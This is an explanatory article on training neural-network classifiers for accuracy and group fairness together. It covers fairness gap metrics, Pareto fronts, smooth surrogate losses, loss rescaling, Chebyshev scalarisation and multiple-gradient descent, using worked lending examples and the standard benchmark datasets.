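# Training neural networks for accuracy and group fairness together: Pareto fronts and hypervolume evaluation

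## Classifiers judged on two objectives at once

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve and those to reject. Developers usually train one to make as few mistakes as possible, but a model that makes few mistakes overall can still reject one demographic group far more often than another. Machine learning researchers who study group fairness measure such differences and look for ways to reduce them. Reducing them often lowers accuracy, so anyone who builds or audits a classifier has to try to keep both the error and the gap between groups low.

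A hypothetical lender tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The lender knows who repaid. Repayment is the positive label and approval is the positive prediction.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 360 | 140 |
| Repaid, model rejects | 40 | 60 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 60 | 40 |
| Defaulted, model rejects | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

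The model rejects 100 repayers and approves 100 defaulters, so it is wrong about 200 of the 1,000 people and its error is 0.20. It approves 70% of group A (420 of 600) and 45% of group B (180 of 400).

Deleting the column that records the group would probably not help much. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach ineffective because other features can still predict the group. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a postcode standing in for race. The lender therefore has to use the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups, to measure the gap directly.

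### Measuring the gap

Write Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true label and S for the group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)| = |0.70 − 0.45| = 0.25

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among actual positives only, here the people who repaid. It is the difference in true positive rates, 360 of 400 in group A against 140 of 200 in group B:

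|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1)| = |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20

Equalised odds is stricter because it requires both the true positive rates and the false positive rates to match. The lender's true positive rates differ by 0.20. Its false positive rates differ by 0.10, since the model approves 30% of defaulters in group A and 20% in group B. Researchers who want a single number have to combine the two differences. Le Quy and colleagues add them, which gives 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 2. *FairBalance* (2021), a paper on preparing training data for equalised odds, averages them, which gives 0.15. Someone who compared the two figures without checking the definitions would think they described two models, one twice as fair as the other.

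The equal opportunity gap also depends on which outcome is coded as positive. Hardt and colleagues treat the positive label as the advantageous outcome, such as repaying a loan, but in several standard datasets it is the bad outcome, such as default or rearrest. If the lender had coded default as positive, the equal opportunity gap would be the difference between the shares of defaulters the model correctly identifies in each group (70% and 80%), or 0.10 instead of 0.20. The demographic parity gap would stay at 0.25.

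Researchers disagree about which gap to use. The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 67% in group A and 50% in group B. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who repay, so it would have a demographic parity gap of 0.17, but its equal opportunity gap would be zero and it would satisfy equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues object that a perfect model can fail demographic parity in this way. They add that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group.

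The argument for demographic parity is that it does not rely on the labels. Equal opportunity and equalised odds depend on the record of who repaid or reoffended, which can be skewed. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) gives the example of recidivism data, which covers only the re-offenders whom the police caught. Error has the same weakness, since it is measured against the same labels. The choice of criterion therefore depends partly on how far one trusts the data.

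### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose the lender trains four more models and measures the error and the demographic parity gap of each. M1 is the original.

| Model | Error | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | stays |
| M2 | 0.23 | 0.12 | stays |
| M3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | out: M2 has the same error and a smaller gap |
| M4 | 0.29 | 0.14 | out: M2 is better on both |
| M5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | stays |

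One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. M2 dominates M3 and M4, so there is no reason to deploy M3 or M4 if only these two objectives matter. Neither M1 nor M3 dominates M4, because M4 has a smaller gap than both. No model dominates M1, M2 or M5, and choosing among them means trading some of one objective for more of the other.

The Pareto front consists of the objective values of all models that no attainable model dominates. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define essentially the same curve as a minimisation. For each accuracy level ψ, take every model h in some class, such as neural networks of a given design, and find

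τ\*(ψ) = min Φ(h) subject to acc(h) ≥ ψ

where Φ(h) is the gap and acc(h) the accuracy over the whole population. Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has the whole population. Training also works on smooth surrogate losses in place of the real metrics, and it does not reliably find the best model even for those.

Training yields an estimated front, which consists of the candidates left after the dominated ones are discarded. Wei and Niethammer trained 1,500 networks on the Adult income data, using 15 weightings and 100 train-test splits. After they compared the networks on prediction loss and a causal measure of the gap between men and women, 44 remained. A competing method based on adversarial training also produced 1,500 candidates, of which 13 remained.

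An estimated front also depends on the test sample. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated the same trained model on two test splits of the COMPAS recidivism data and got two different curves. One curve looked clearly worse for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66. A small difference between two published fronts is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

The ideal point combines the best value of each objective taken alone. For the lender's five models it is (0.20, 0.00), which pairs M1's error with M5's gap, and none of the models reaches it. A preference vector is the set of weights given to the objectives in one training run or one query of a model. With weights of 0.9 on error and 0.1 on the gap, M1 has the lowest weighted sum, at 0.205 against 0.219 for M2. M2 has the lowest sum when the weights are equal, and M5 has the lowest when they are 0.3 on error and 0.7 on the gap.

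Such weights reflect a preference only if the objectives are on comparable scales, and a training loss and a fairness loss usually are not. Wei and Niethammer therefore train for each objective alone first, record the smallest and largest values that occur, and use these values to rescale both objectives.

### The constant classifier

M5 approves everybody, so its approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all 100% in both groups, and its gap is zero by all three criteria. Its error is 0.40 because 400 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction trivially satisfies equalised odds, and a constant classifier can be built for any dataset. A gap of zero reported without the error is therefore no evidence that a classifier is useful.

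The constant classifier also limits how far a front can extend. A model with a higher error than the best constant prediction cannot be on the front, because the constant has lower error and no gap. On Adult, where about a quarter of people have the positive label, predicting "no" for everyone gives an error of about 0.25. At the accuracy end, *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, reports an error of 0.147 and a demographic parity gap of 0.167 between men and women for an ordinary network trained with no fairness term. The front for that kind of network on Adult lies roughly between those two points.

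On some tasks, trained models are only slightly more accurate than a constant prediction. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on several tasks built from US census surveys. On income, the constant was right 63.1% of the time and gradient-boosted trees 79.7%. On residential mobility, the figures were 73.6% and 75.7%, and logistic regression reached 73.7%. Han and colleagues measured a demographic parity gap between men and women of only 0.2 percentage points on the mobility task. The gap is probably that small because an ordinary model for this task is already close to a constant, so it is weak evidence of fairness.

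The constant is the end of many estimated fronts, but the true front often reaches zero earlier. Suppose the lender keeps M1's decisions, and then approves 100 of the 220 people in group B whom M1 rejected, drawing them by lot. Both groups now have an approval rate of 70%. On average the draw picks 27 people who repay and 73 who default, so total mistakes rise from 200 to about 245. The result, an error of 0.245 with no gap, dominates M5 easily. M5 was on the estimated front only because nobody had tried anything better at that end. (The lottery does require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides.)

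### Why keep several models

Moving from M1 to M2 reduces the gap by 13 points and adds 30 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Moving from M2 to M5 removes the last 12 points and adds 170 mistakes per 1,000. Most people would consider the first trade before the second, but whether either is worth making depends on how much a wrong rejection harms an applicant, how much a default costs the lender, and how much weight equal approval rates deserve. Managers, regulators or courts are responsible for that decision. An engineer who fixes the weights on the two objectives before training makes it for them, without knowing how many mistakes each reduction in the gap will add.

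Wei and Niethammer propose providing a set of networks, ranging from accurate but unfair to fair but inaccurate, from which a regulator or another interested party can choose. Taufiq and colleagues argue that a uniform limit, such as a gap below 10% on every dataset, is impractical. They compare a community where crime rates are the same across racial groups with one where they differ for historical reasons. The same limit would reduce accuracy much more in the second. One can still accept a uniform limit on the ground that people are owed equal treatment no matter how much accuracy is lost, but even then it helps to know how much that is.

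The preferred weighting can also change after training, when a regulator tightens a rule or the lender moves into a new market. Ding and colleagues found that the size of the gaps between groups, and the effect of methods meant to reduce them, varied greatly between US states. Training on one state and testing on another could raise or lower accuracy and fairness. A lender with a set of models can at least re-measure all of them on the new population and choose again.

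A set of models takes more work to produce and evaluate than a single model. Taufiq and colleagues write that the usual methods need hundreds or even thousands of training runs to trace the curve well, and every model in the set needs testing before it can be responsibly deployed. If the law fixes the permitted gap and nobody expects it to change, training one model under that constraint is simpler. Comparing two methods that each produce a set also requires a score for whole sets, such as hypervolume, the area that a set dominates.

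### The recurring datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 118 used Adult, 81 used COMPAS, 19 used Bank, 16 used CelebA and 11 used Default. Despite published criticism of several of these datasets, recent papers still rely on a few public datasets. *FairRF* (2026), on searching for fair model configurations, uses Adult, COMPAS and Bank, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the ACS tasks.

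- Adult has 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey; the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the sensitive attribute is usually sex or race.
- COMPAS has 7,214 records of defendants in Broward County, Florida (6,172 after the usual cleaning); the task is to predict rearrest within two years, with race or sex as the sensitive attribute.
- Default has 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan in 2005; the task is to predict whether a client will default the next month, usually with sex as the sensitive attribute.
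- Bank has 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns; the task is to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit, with age or marital status as the sensitive attribute.
- The ACS tasks of Ding and colleagues cover income, public health insurance, residential mobility, employment and commuting time, with 0.6 to 3.2 million records each for the whole US in 2018 and sex or race as the usual sensitive attribute; *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) treats the income task as a larger, modern version of Adult.
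- CelebA, from Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, has 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes each; typical tasks are to predict "smiling", "wavy hair" or "attractive", with gender or age as the sensitive attribute.
- UTKFace has 23,705 face images; in the benchmark by Han and colleagues the task is to predict an age class, with gender or race as the sensitive attribute.
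- FairFace, from Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, has 108,501 face images with labels for gender, age group and seven race groups, so one label can serve as the target and another as the sensitive attribute.
- Jigsaw, from Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, has nearly 2 million online comments; the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and the sensitive attribute is the gender or race that a comment mentions, which annotators recorded for 450,000 of them, and not that of its writer.

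## Turning a fairness criterion into a loss a network can be trained on

A neural network learns by gradient descent. Each step computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. This fails for the fairness gaps because they depend on yes-or-no decisions. The lender's network gives each applicant a score z, and the lender approves if z is above zero, which is the same as a predicted probability above 0.5. If a repayer's score rises from −0.8 to −0.7, the applicant is still rejected and the gap doesn't change. When a score crosses zero, the gap jumps by one person's share, which is 1/200 for a repayer in group B. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

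The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no step with a smooth function φ(z) and leave the rest of the formula alone. For the equal opportunity gap this gives

D = (1/n_A) Σ φ(z_i) − (1/n_B) Σ φ(z_i)

where the sums run over the actual positives in group A and group B, and n_A and n_B count them. Summing over all members of each group gives a surrogate for the demographic parity gap. For equalised odds, Taufiq and colleagues add the absolute differences among actual positives and among actual negatives. (Their metric averages the same two differences, so the loss runs on twice the scale of the metric.)

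Common choices of φ are:

- **Difference in mean scores:** φ(z) = z.
- **Sigmoid:** φ(z) = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that D is the difference in mean predicted probability.
- **Steep sigmoid:** φ(z) = σ(wz) with w above 1, which Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, propose.
- **Hyperbolic tangent:** φ(z) = tanh(c · max(0, z)), which Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, introduce with c = 3.

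The hyperbolic tangent is exactly zero for everyone the model rejects and rises towards one for everyone it approves. Padh and colleagues prove that it converges to the step as c grows. The steep sigmoid also converges to the step as w grows, except at a score of exactly zero, so the theorem is no reason to prefer one over the other. As either curve approaches a step, its gradient away from the threshold approaches zero. The hyperbolic tangent has no gradient for rejected applicants, so the fairness loss can raise their scores only indirectly, through weights they share with approved applicants.

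### When the surrogate is zero and the gap is not

Suppose each group has ten people who would repay a loan. The model gives all ten in group A a probability of 0.6, so the lender approves them all. In group B, it gives five people 0.9 and the other five 0.3, so the lender approves half. The equal opportunity gap is 0.50, even though the mean probability is 0.6 in both groups.

| φ | Mean in A | Mean in B | Difference |
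|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Raw score | 0.405 | 0.675 | −0.270 |
| Sigmoid | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| Steep sigmoid, w = 5 | 0.884 | 0.507 | 0.377 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, c = 1 | 0.385 | 0.488 | −0.103 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, c = 3 | 0.839 | 0.500 | 0.339 |

Training on the plain sigmoid would not reduce this gap. The raw score and the tangent with c = 1 give a gap with the wrong sign, as if group B were favoured. The steeper curves come much closer to the real gap. If φ is within γ of the actual 0-or-1 decision for every person, the real gap can exceed the surrogate gap by at most 2γ.

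Raw scores have another defect. Adding the same constant to everyone's score can move many people across the threshold without changing the difference in means, as Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. They also found that on 1,000 training points from Adult, tightening the fairness constraint had no effect on the real gap when the classifier was flexible. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to satisfy the constraint by moving a few people's scores a long way, which changes hardly any decisions. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, more than 5% of test points on Adult and COMPAS lay unusually far from the decision boundary, and such points can dominate a mean of raw scores. A function that stays between 0 and 1 limits how much any one person can contribute.

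The measured results mostly agree. On Adult, Padh and colleagues report a demographic parity gap of 0.19 for an unconstrained model (error 0.17), 0.20 for one trained with the raw-score surrogate (error 0.18) and 0.09 for their own network (error 0.18). On Dutch census data, the raw-score method had a smaller gap than their network (0.03 against 0.08) but a higher error (0.23 against 0.19). The two methods also used different models and optimisers, so these differences cannot be attributed to the choice of φ alone.

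Shrinking a network's scores can also lower a bounded surrogate without changing any decision. Suppose group A's scores are all 2 and group B's are all −2, so that the sigmoid difference is 0.76. Dividing every score by ten reduces the difference to 0.10. The prediction loss counteracts this by penalising predictions that are less confident than they could be, but this effect weakens as the weight on fairness rises.

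### Estimating the gap from a mini-batch

Networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, with one weight update per batch. A prediction loss averages over everyone in the batch. A gap depends on the smallest group in it. If a group makes up 10% of the data and 20% of its members have the positive label, a batch of 256 contains on average

256 × 0.10 × 0.20 ≈ 5

of its positives. One person then moves the group's true positive rate by 20 percentage points. About one batch in 175 contains none of them, and code that does not handle this case divides by zero.

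Suppose the model approves 70% of positives in both groups, and the other 90% of the data has the same base rate, so it supplies about 46 positives in a batch of 256. The real gap is zero, but the gap measured on a batch has a standard deviation of about 0.21, as large as the lender's equal opportunity gap. (The smooth surrogate varies somewhat less than the actual decisions.) The standard deviation falls to 0.11 with batches of 1,024 and to 0.05 with batches of 4,096. Drawing half of each batch from each group also reduces it, to about 0.13 for a batch of 256, but the prediction loss then needs weights to restore the true group shares.

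Noise in the signed difference would only slow training down, because it averages out over many batches, but taking the absolute value prevents that averaging. In the example above, the absolute gap averages about 0.17 per batch even though the model's true gap is zero. Part of that loss comes from the spread of scores within each group, so minimising it also pushes all scores towards the same value, and the model back towards a constant classifier.

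*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that its penalty has a bias of this kind and removes it by drawing batches of random size. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021) instead penalises a measure of statistical dependence between prediction and group, rewritten as the maximum, over an auxiliary matrix, of an average over single examples. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss and the matrix to raise it. Each batch then gives an unbiased gradient, and the paper proves convergence for any batch size, including one. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), which extends this approach, compared methods on Adult at batch sizes of 2 and 8, and most of the other methods did worse than they had on the full data. Batches that small matter when a large model fills a machine's memory, but for a small network on tabular data, it is simpler to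 use a bigger batch.

### Putting the two losses on one scale

Cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss, starts near 0.69 for a two-class network that has learned nothing and might fall to 0.30. A gap surrogate might move between 0.20 and zero. Equal weights on the two would then mostly reward accuracy, whether training adds the weighted losses or minimises the larger of them (Chebyshev scalarisation). Wei and Niethammer, who call standardisation crucial, proceed as follows:

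1. Train with all the weight on the prediction loss R. Record the smallest and largest values it takes on any mini-batch in any epoch, R_min and R_max.
2. Train again with all the weight on the fairness loss U, and record U_min and U_max in the same way.
3. Replace R with (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min) and U with (U − U_min)/(U_max − U_min).
4. Keep these four numbers fixed, and train one model for each setting of the weights on the rescaled losses.

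With the ranges above, R̃ = (R − 0.30)/0.39 and Ũ = U/0.20. At equal weights, a 0.01 fall in the surrogate now counts about as much as a 0.02 fall in cross-entropy.

The procedure requires two extra training runs and takes its extremes from single batches. Because of the noise described above, one unusual batch could set U_max several times too high, which would shrink the fairness loss in every later run. The range can also be too narrow. An untrained network often gives everyone similar scores, so a run that trains only for fairness may never produce a gap as large as an accurate model's. Measuring both losses on a fixed validation set at the end of both runs would avoid these problems.

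Padh and colleagues instead divide each gradient by the initial value of its loss. This needs no extra runs but is risky when a fairness loss starts close to zero. Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning*, found a large difference in scale between the losses on the Default data and changed how often they sampled each preference vector, without rescaling the losses. A weight of 0.5 on the fairness loss can therefore give fairness quite different emphasis in different papers.

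### Training against a second head

Adversarial methods do without a formula for the gap. The network has a shared encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and two output heads. One head predicts the label and the other predicts the sensitive attribute. Between the encoder and the sensitive-attribute head sits a gradient reversal layer. It passes values forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. If L_y and L_s are the two heads' prediction losses, η is the step size and λ the weight on fairness, each update is

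- label head: weights ← weights − η ∇L_y
- sensitive-attribute head: weights ← weights − ηλ ∇L_s
- encoder: weights ← weights − η(∇L_y − λ ∇L_s)

The sensitive-attribute head learns to predict the group, while the encoder learns to make that harder and still support the label prediction. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* uses this layer because the sensitive attribute changes between training tasks, and training a separate adversary for each task would take too much computation. The adversarial baseline in Wei and Niethammer uses a separate network that predicts the group from only the classifier's final score. They alternate between training the adversary for one epoch and the classifier for one mini-batch.

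An adversary trained to predict group from the scores would detect the problem in the example with ten repayers per group, since a score of 0.6 always means group A. The adversarial penalty can also apply when approval rates are already equal. If everyone in group A had 0.6 and everyone in group B had 0.9, the lender would approve them all and the gap would be zero, yet the adversary could still identify every person's group. Adversarial training aims to make the score (or representation) independent of group, which is stricter than equal rates at one threshold. Training the adversary on everyone corresponds to demographic parity, while training it only on actual positives corresponds to equal opportunity.

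A high loss on the sensitive-attribute head may mean that the representation holds no information about the group, or that the head has trained badly. With groups of 60% and 40%, for example, a head that predicts those shares for every input has a cross-entropy of 0.67. To tell the two causes apart, one can freeze the encoder and train a new classifier to predict the group from the encoder's output.

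### Checks before training

Padh and colleagues and Ruchte and Grabocka both write the fairness loss as a signed difference. Minimising "A minus B" pushes the difference past zero until the model favours group B. If the model favoured B to begin with, the gap widens from the first step. Lohaus and colleagues use a signed term deliberately, varying its weight to search for the point where the real gap crosses zero. Their guarantee requires a strongly convex problem, and training a neural network is not one. For most purposes the absolute value or the square is safer. A constant classifier minimises either one, so the prediction loss has to keep some weight. Padh and colleagues add 0.1 times the cross-entropy to the fairness loss for this reason.

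The sums must cover the right people and use the right denominators. Ruchte and Grabocka print an equal opportunity loss that divides both sums by the total number of people instead of the number of positives in each group. The lender has 400 repayers in group A and 200 in group B. If φ were 0.8 for all of them, the correct surrogate would be zero, but the printed one would be 0.16. For more than two groups, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, a paper on a library of fairness losses, compare each group's rate with the overall rate and divide the difference by the overall rate, so that a model cannot lower the loss merely by approving fewer people in every group. They warn that separate terms for race and sex do not cover intersections such as black women.

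All these surrogates use a score of zero as the threshold. If the lender will approve only above a probability of 0.7, the developer should subtract the score at that probability, 0.85, from every z before applying φ.

The surrogate and the thresholded gap need not be equal, but they should fall together on validation data. *FRAPPE* (2023) reports a run on Adult in which only 0.1% of the training data, a few dozen people, had a recorded sensitive attribute. The fairness penalty on the training data soon vanished, while the gap in false positive rates on the test data kept growing. A few short runs at different penalty weights are enough to check for this, if both the surrogate and the gap are recorded at each epoch on validation data with group labels. If the surrogate falls on validation data but the gap does not, a steeper φ may help. If both fall only on the training data, the model has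 probably overfitted to too few group labels, and a steeper φ will not help.

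## Training a separate model for each trade-off

With the prediction loss R and the fairness loss U on comparable scales, a developer can add them, minimise the sum by gradient descent, and repeat with other weights until there are enough models to choose from. Wei and Niethammer point out that almost every method that reduces unfairness during training already minimises

error + λ × unfairness

with the second term as a penalty. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so λ = 0.25 has the same minimiser as weights of 0.8 on error and 0.2 on unfairness.

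### What a weighted sum can and cannot reach

A model that minimises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal if both weights are positive. Suppose θ minimises w₁R + w₂U, and some other model θ′ dominates it. Then R(θ′) ≤ R(θ) and U(θ′) ≤ U(θ), with at least one strict inequality. Because both weights are positive, θ′ has a smaller weighted sum than θ, which is a contradiction. The argument fails if a weight is zero. For example, if w₂ = 0, two equally accurate models have the same weighted sum even if their fairness gaps differ, so a minimiser can be dominated.

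The proof covers only exact minimisers of the two losses, and gradient descent on a neural network may stop somewhere else.

The converse is false because some Pareto-optimal models do not minimise the weighted sum for any choice of weights. Three models with rescaled losses can illustrate this, with weight w on R and 1 − w on U.

| Model | R | U | Weighted sum | Larger weighted loss at equal weights |
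|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| T | 1 | 0 | w | 0.5 |

No model dominates Q, but minimising a weighted sum never selects it. Either w or 1 − w is always at most 0.5, so P or T always has a lower sum than Q's 0.6. On a plot of the two losses, minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the origin and choosing the last model it touches. A model in a dent in the front is never the last one.

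The front has no such dents if the losses are convex functions of the model's parameters and at least one is strictly convex. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) restates the classical result that every Pareto-optimal model then minimises the weighted sum of the losses for some weights, or is a limit of such minimisers. Logistic regression can meet this condition but a neural network does not, so a developer who trains networks has no guarantee that varying the weights will reach every Pareto-optimal model, or that it will miss some.

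Chebyshev scalarisation minimises the larger of the two weighted losses instead of their sum:

max{w₁(R − R\*), w₂(U − U\*)}

Here (R\*, U\*) is the ideal point, which rescaling moves to (0, 0). With equal weights, the expression is 0.3 for Q and 0.5 for P and T, so Q is the best of the three. Every Pareto-optimal model minimises this expression for some weights. On a continuous front, the minimum usually lies where the two weighted losses are equal, so the weights determine the ratio of the losses. For example, weights of 0.2 on R and 0.8 on U give a model whose R is four times its U.

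The guarantee is weaker in the other direction. If a fourth model had losses of (0.6, 0.5), it would dominate Q, but its score would also be 0.3, and Chebyshev scalarisation could return either. The maximum also makes training less smooth, because each update follows the gradient of only the loss that is currently larger. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, use a smoothed version,

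(1/τ) log Σ exp(τ wᵢ|Lᵢ − Lᵢ\*|)

which approaches the maximum as τ grows and lets both losses contribute to every update.

It is unclear how much the dents matter in practice. If R and U are the rescaled error and gap, the lender could toss a coin to send each applicant to P or T. The expected error would be the average of the two models' errors, 0.5. Each group's approval rate would also be an average, so the gap would be at most 0.5, and the coin toss would dominate Q. Chebyshev scalarisation's ability to reach models like Q is a clear advantage only when the lender needs a single model that treats identical applicants identically, which a bank probably does. The measured results do not settle the choice either, since the weighted-sum version of Celik and colleagues' method beat its Chebyshev version on three of four fairness datasets.

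### Wei and Niethammer's experiment

Wei and Niethammer chose Chebyshev scalarisation because it can reach dents. Their algorithm is short:

1. Split the data into a training half and a test half.
2. For each λ in a fixed list that includes 0 and 1, train a network to minimise max{(1 − λ)R, λU} on the rescaled losses.
3. Repeat for many splits and pool all the networks.
4. Measure each network on its own test half and discard the dominated ones.

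They trained 1,500 networks (one for each of 15 values of λ on each of 100 splits) in each of three settings: Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute, Adult with race, and COMPAS with race. Each network trained for 500 epochs.

The fairness loss compares the groups' average activations in the network's last hidden layer. The averages give most weight to people whose group is hard to guess from their other features. A man whose other features give him a 95% chance of being a man gets a weight of 0.05, while one with a 50% chance gets 0.5. This weighting is meant to estimate the effect of group membership among people who could plausibly have belonged to either group.

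| Non-dominated networks out of 1,500 | Adult, sex | Adult, race | COMPAS, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, loss on the last hidden layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, loss on all hidden layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
| Adversarial training | 13 | 9 | 27 |

The counts favour Wei and Niethammer's method, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of Chebyshev scalarisation. The counts use the causal measure that their networks were trained on, while the adversarial method had a different fairness loss. The adversarial classifier also got fewer updates on Adult, about 230 including two epochs of pre-training, compared with about 8,000 for the Chebyshev networks. Wei and Niethammer do not report training the same network on the same two losses with a weighted sum, which would test the scalarisation itself.

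The number of non-dominated points is also a poor measure of quality, because one excellent network could dominate the other 1,499 and leave a count of one. Pooling the splits probably makes the front too optimistic, since a network can stay on the front because its test half happened to be easy. Wei and Niethammer describe pooling as a way to average out the randomness of the split, but discarding dominated networks keeps the best results rather than averaging them.

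### Lowering both losses at every step

A scalarised run with fixed weights may lower one loss by raising the other, even when a different step would have lowered both. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, recomputes the weights at each step to avoid this. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two losses. MGDA takes the shortest vector that is a weighted average of them, g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, and moves the parameters in the direction −g. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, give the formula for two objectives:

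α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

If α falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the method uses the nearer endpoint, and the step follows the shorter gradient.

Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1). Then g₂ − g₁ = (−1.5, 1), its product with g₂ is 1.75, and its squared length is 3.25. This gives α = 1.75/3.25 ≈ 0.54 and

g ≈ 0.54 × (1, 0) + 0.46 × (−0.5, 1) ≈ (0.31, 0.46)

A small step of size η along −g changes loss i by about −η gᵢ·g. Both products gᵢ·g are 0.31 here, so a step of 0.1 lowers each loss by about 0.031. Fixed weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would have given g = (−0.2, 0.8), whose product with g₁ is −0.2, so the same step would have raised the first loss.

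Scale matters here too but, unlike in a weighted sum, the larger loss gets less of the progress. If the developer multiplies the first loss by ten, g₁ becomes (10, 0) and g becomes about (0.09, 0.94). In its original units, the first loss now falls at a rate of 0.09 instead of 0.31, while the second falls at 0.90. Dividing each gradient by the initial value of its loss, as Padh and colleagues do, prevents this. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) instead divides by the largest loss on any training example.

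When the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, their shortest weighted average is zero and MGDA stops. The model is then Pareto stationary, but a better model may still exist elsewhere. MGDA also doesn't let the developer choose the balance between accuracy and fairness. Du and colleagues started it from several networks and got practically the same solution each time.

Mondal and colleagues try to avoid getting stuck by switching between three kinds of steps. One lowers all the losses together, another gives more weight to losses that are falling too slowly, and a third adds exploration when training stalls. However, they prove convergence only to a Pareto stationary point. They treat people with each combination of sensitive attributes, such as black women, as a separate group.

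### Growing a front from a list of models

Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, use the same shortest-vector calculation with gradients from random batches, and turn it into a method that builds a whole front:

1. Start with a short list of random models (five in their experiments).
2. Add slightly perturbed copies of each model.
3. From each model on the list, run a few short bursts of MGDA steps on random batches, and add the end point of every burst.
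4. Delete the dominated models and return to step 2.

Because the batches are random, the bursts end in different places, so the models in the list spread along the front. The method also removes some models from crowded regions. It stops once the list exceeds 1,500 models or any one chain exceeds 1,000 steps.

Their models are logistic regressions, and their fairness loss for demographic parity is the squared covariance between the sensitive attribute and the raw score. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the front ran from the most accurate model to one with almost no demographic parity gap, which was about 1.5 percentage points less accurate on test data. In a run with sex and race as separate fairness objectives, reducing the gap for one did not require increasing the gap for the other.

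Liu and Vicente compared their method with an ε-constraint method, which minimises the prediction loss under each of a series of evenly spaced limits ε on the covariance. Over 40 datasets, half synthetic and half drawn from Adult, the ε-constraint method produced slightly more points that the other method could not beat. Liu and Vicente's method left fewer gaps in the front and took less computation per model. Both losses are convex in this problem, so the two methods could in principle reach the same models, and they differ in how they space the models and how much computation they need.

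The COMPAS experiment used a non-convex equal opportunity loss, and the ε-constraint method produced no usable front. The most accurate model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of black defendants who did not reoffend, against 17.5% of white defendants who did not. At zero covariance, the figures were 28% and 23%. The remaining gap shows that the covariance tracks the error rates only loosely. Because the dataset was so small, the models were trained and tested on the same data, so these figures may not hold for new defendants.

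A list of 1,500 logistic regressions takes up little space, and each one trains in moments. The same number of neural networks would take a lot of computation to train and would be tedious to test, and Liu and Vicente did not try it. But their method is practical for a lender whose data arrive over time, because the old list can serve as the starting list when new records come in. In a small test, they updated a front for the Adult dataset this way, 2,000 records at a time.

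### Steering towards a chosen balance

Other gradient methods let the developer choose where on the front each run should end. ParetoMTL (Lin et al., 2019) divides the plane of the two losses into sectors, one around each preference vector, and searches for a solution in each sector. EPO (Mahapatra and Rajan, 2020) searches for the point where the front meets a given ray from the origin. It lets one loss rise temporarily if that brings the pair of losses closer to the ray.

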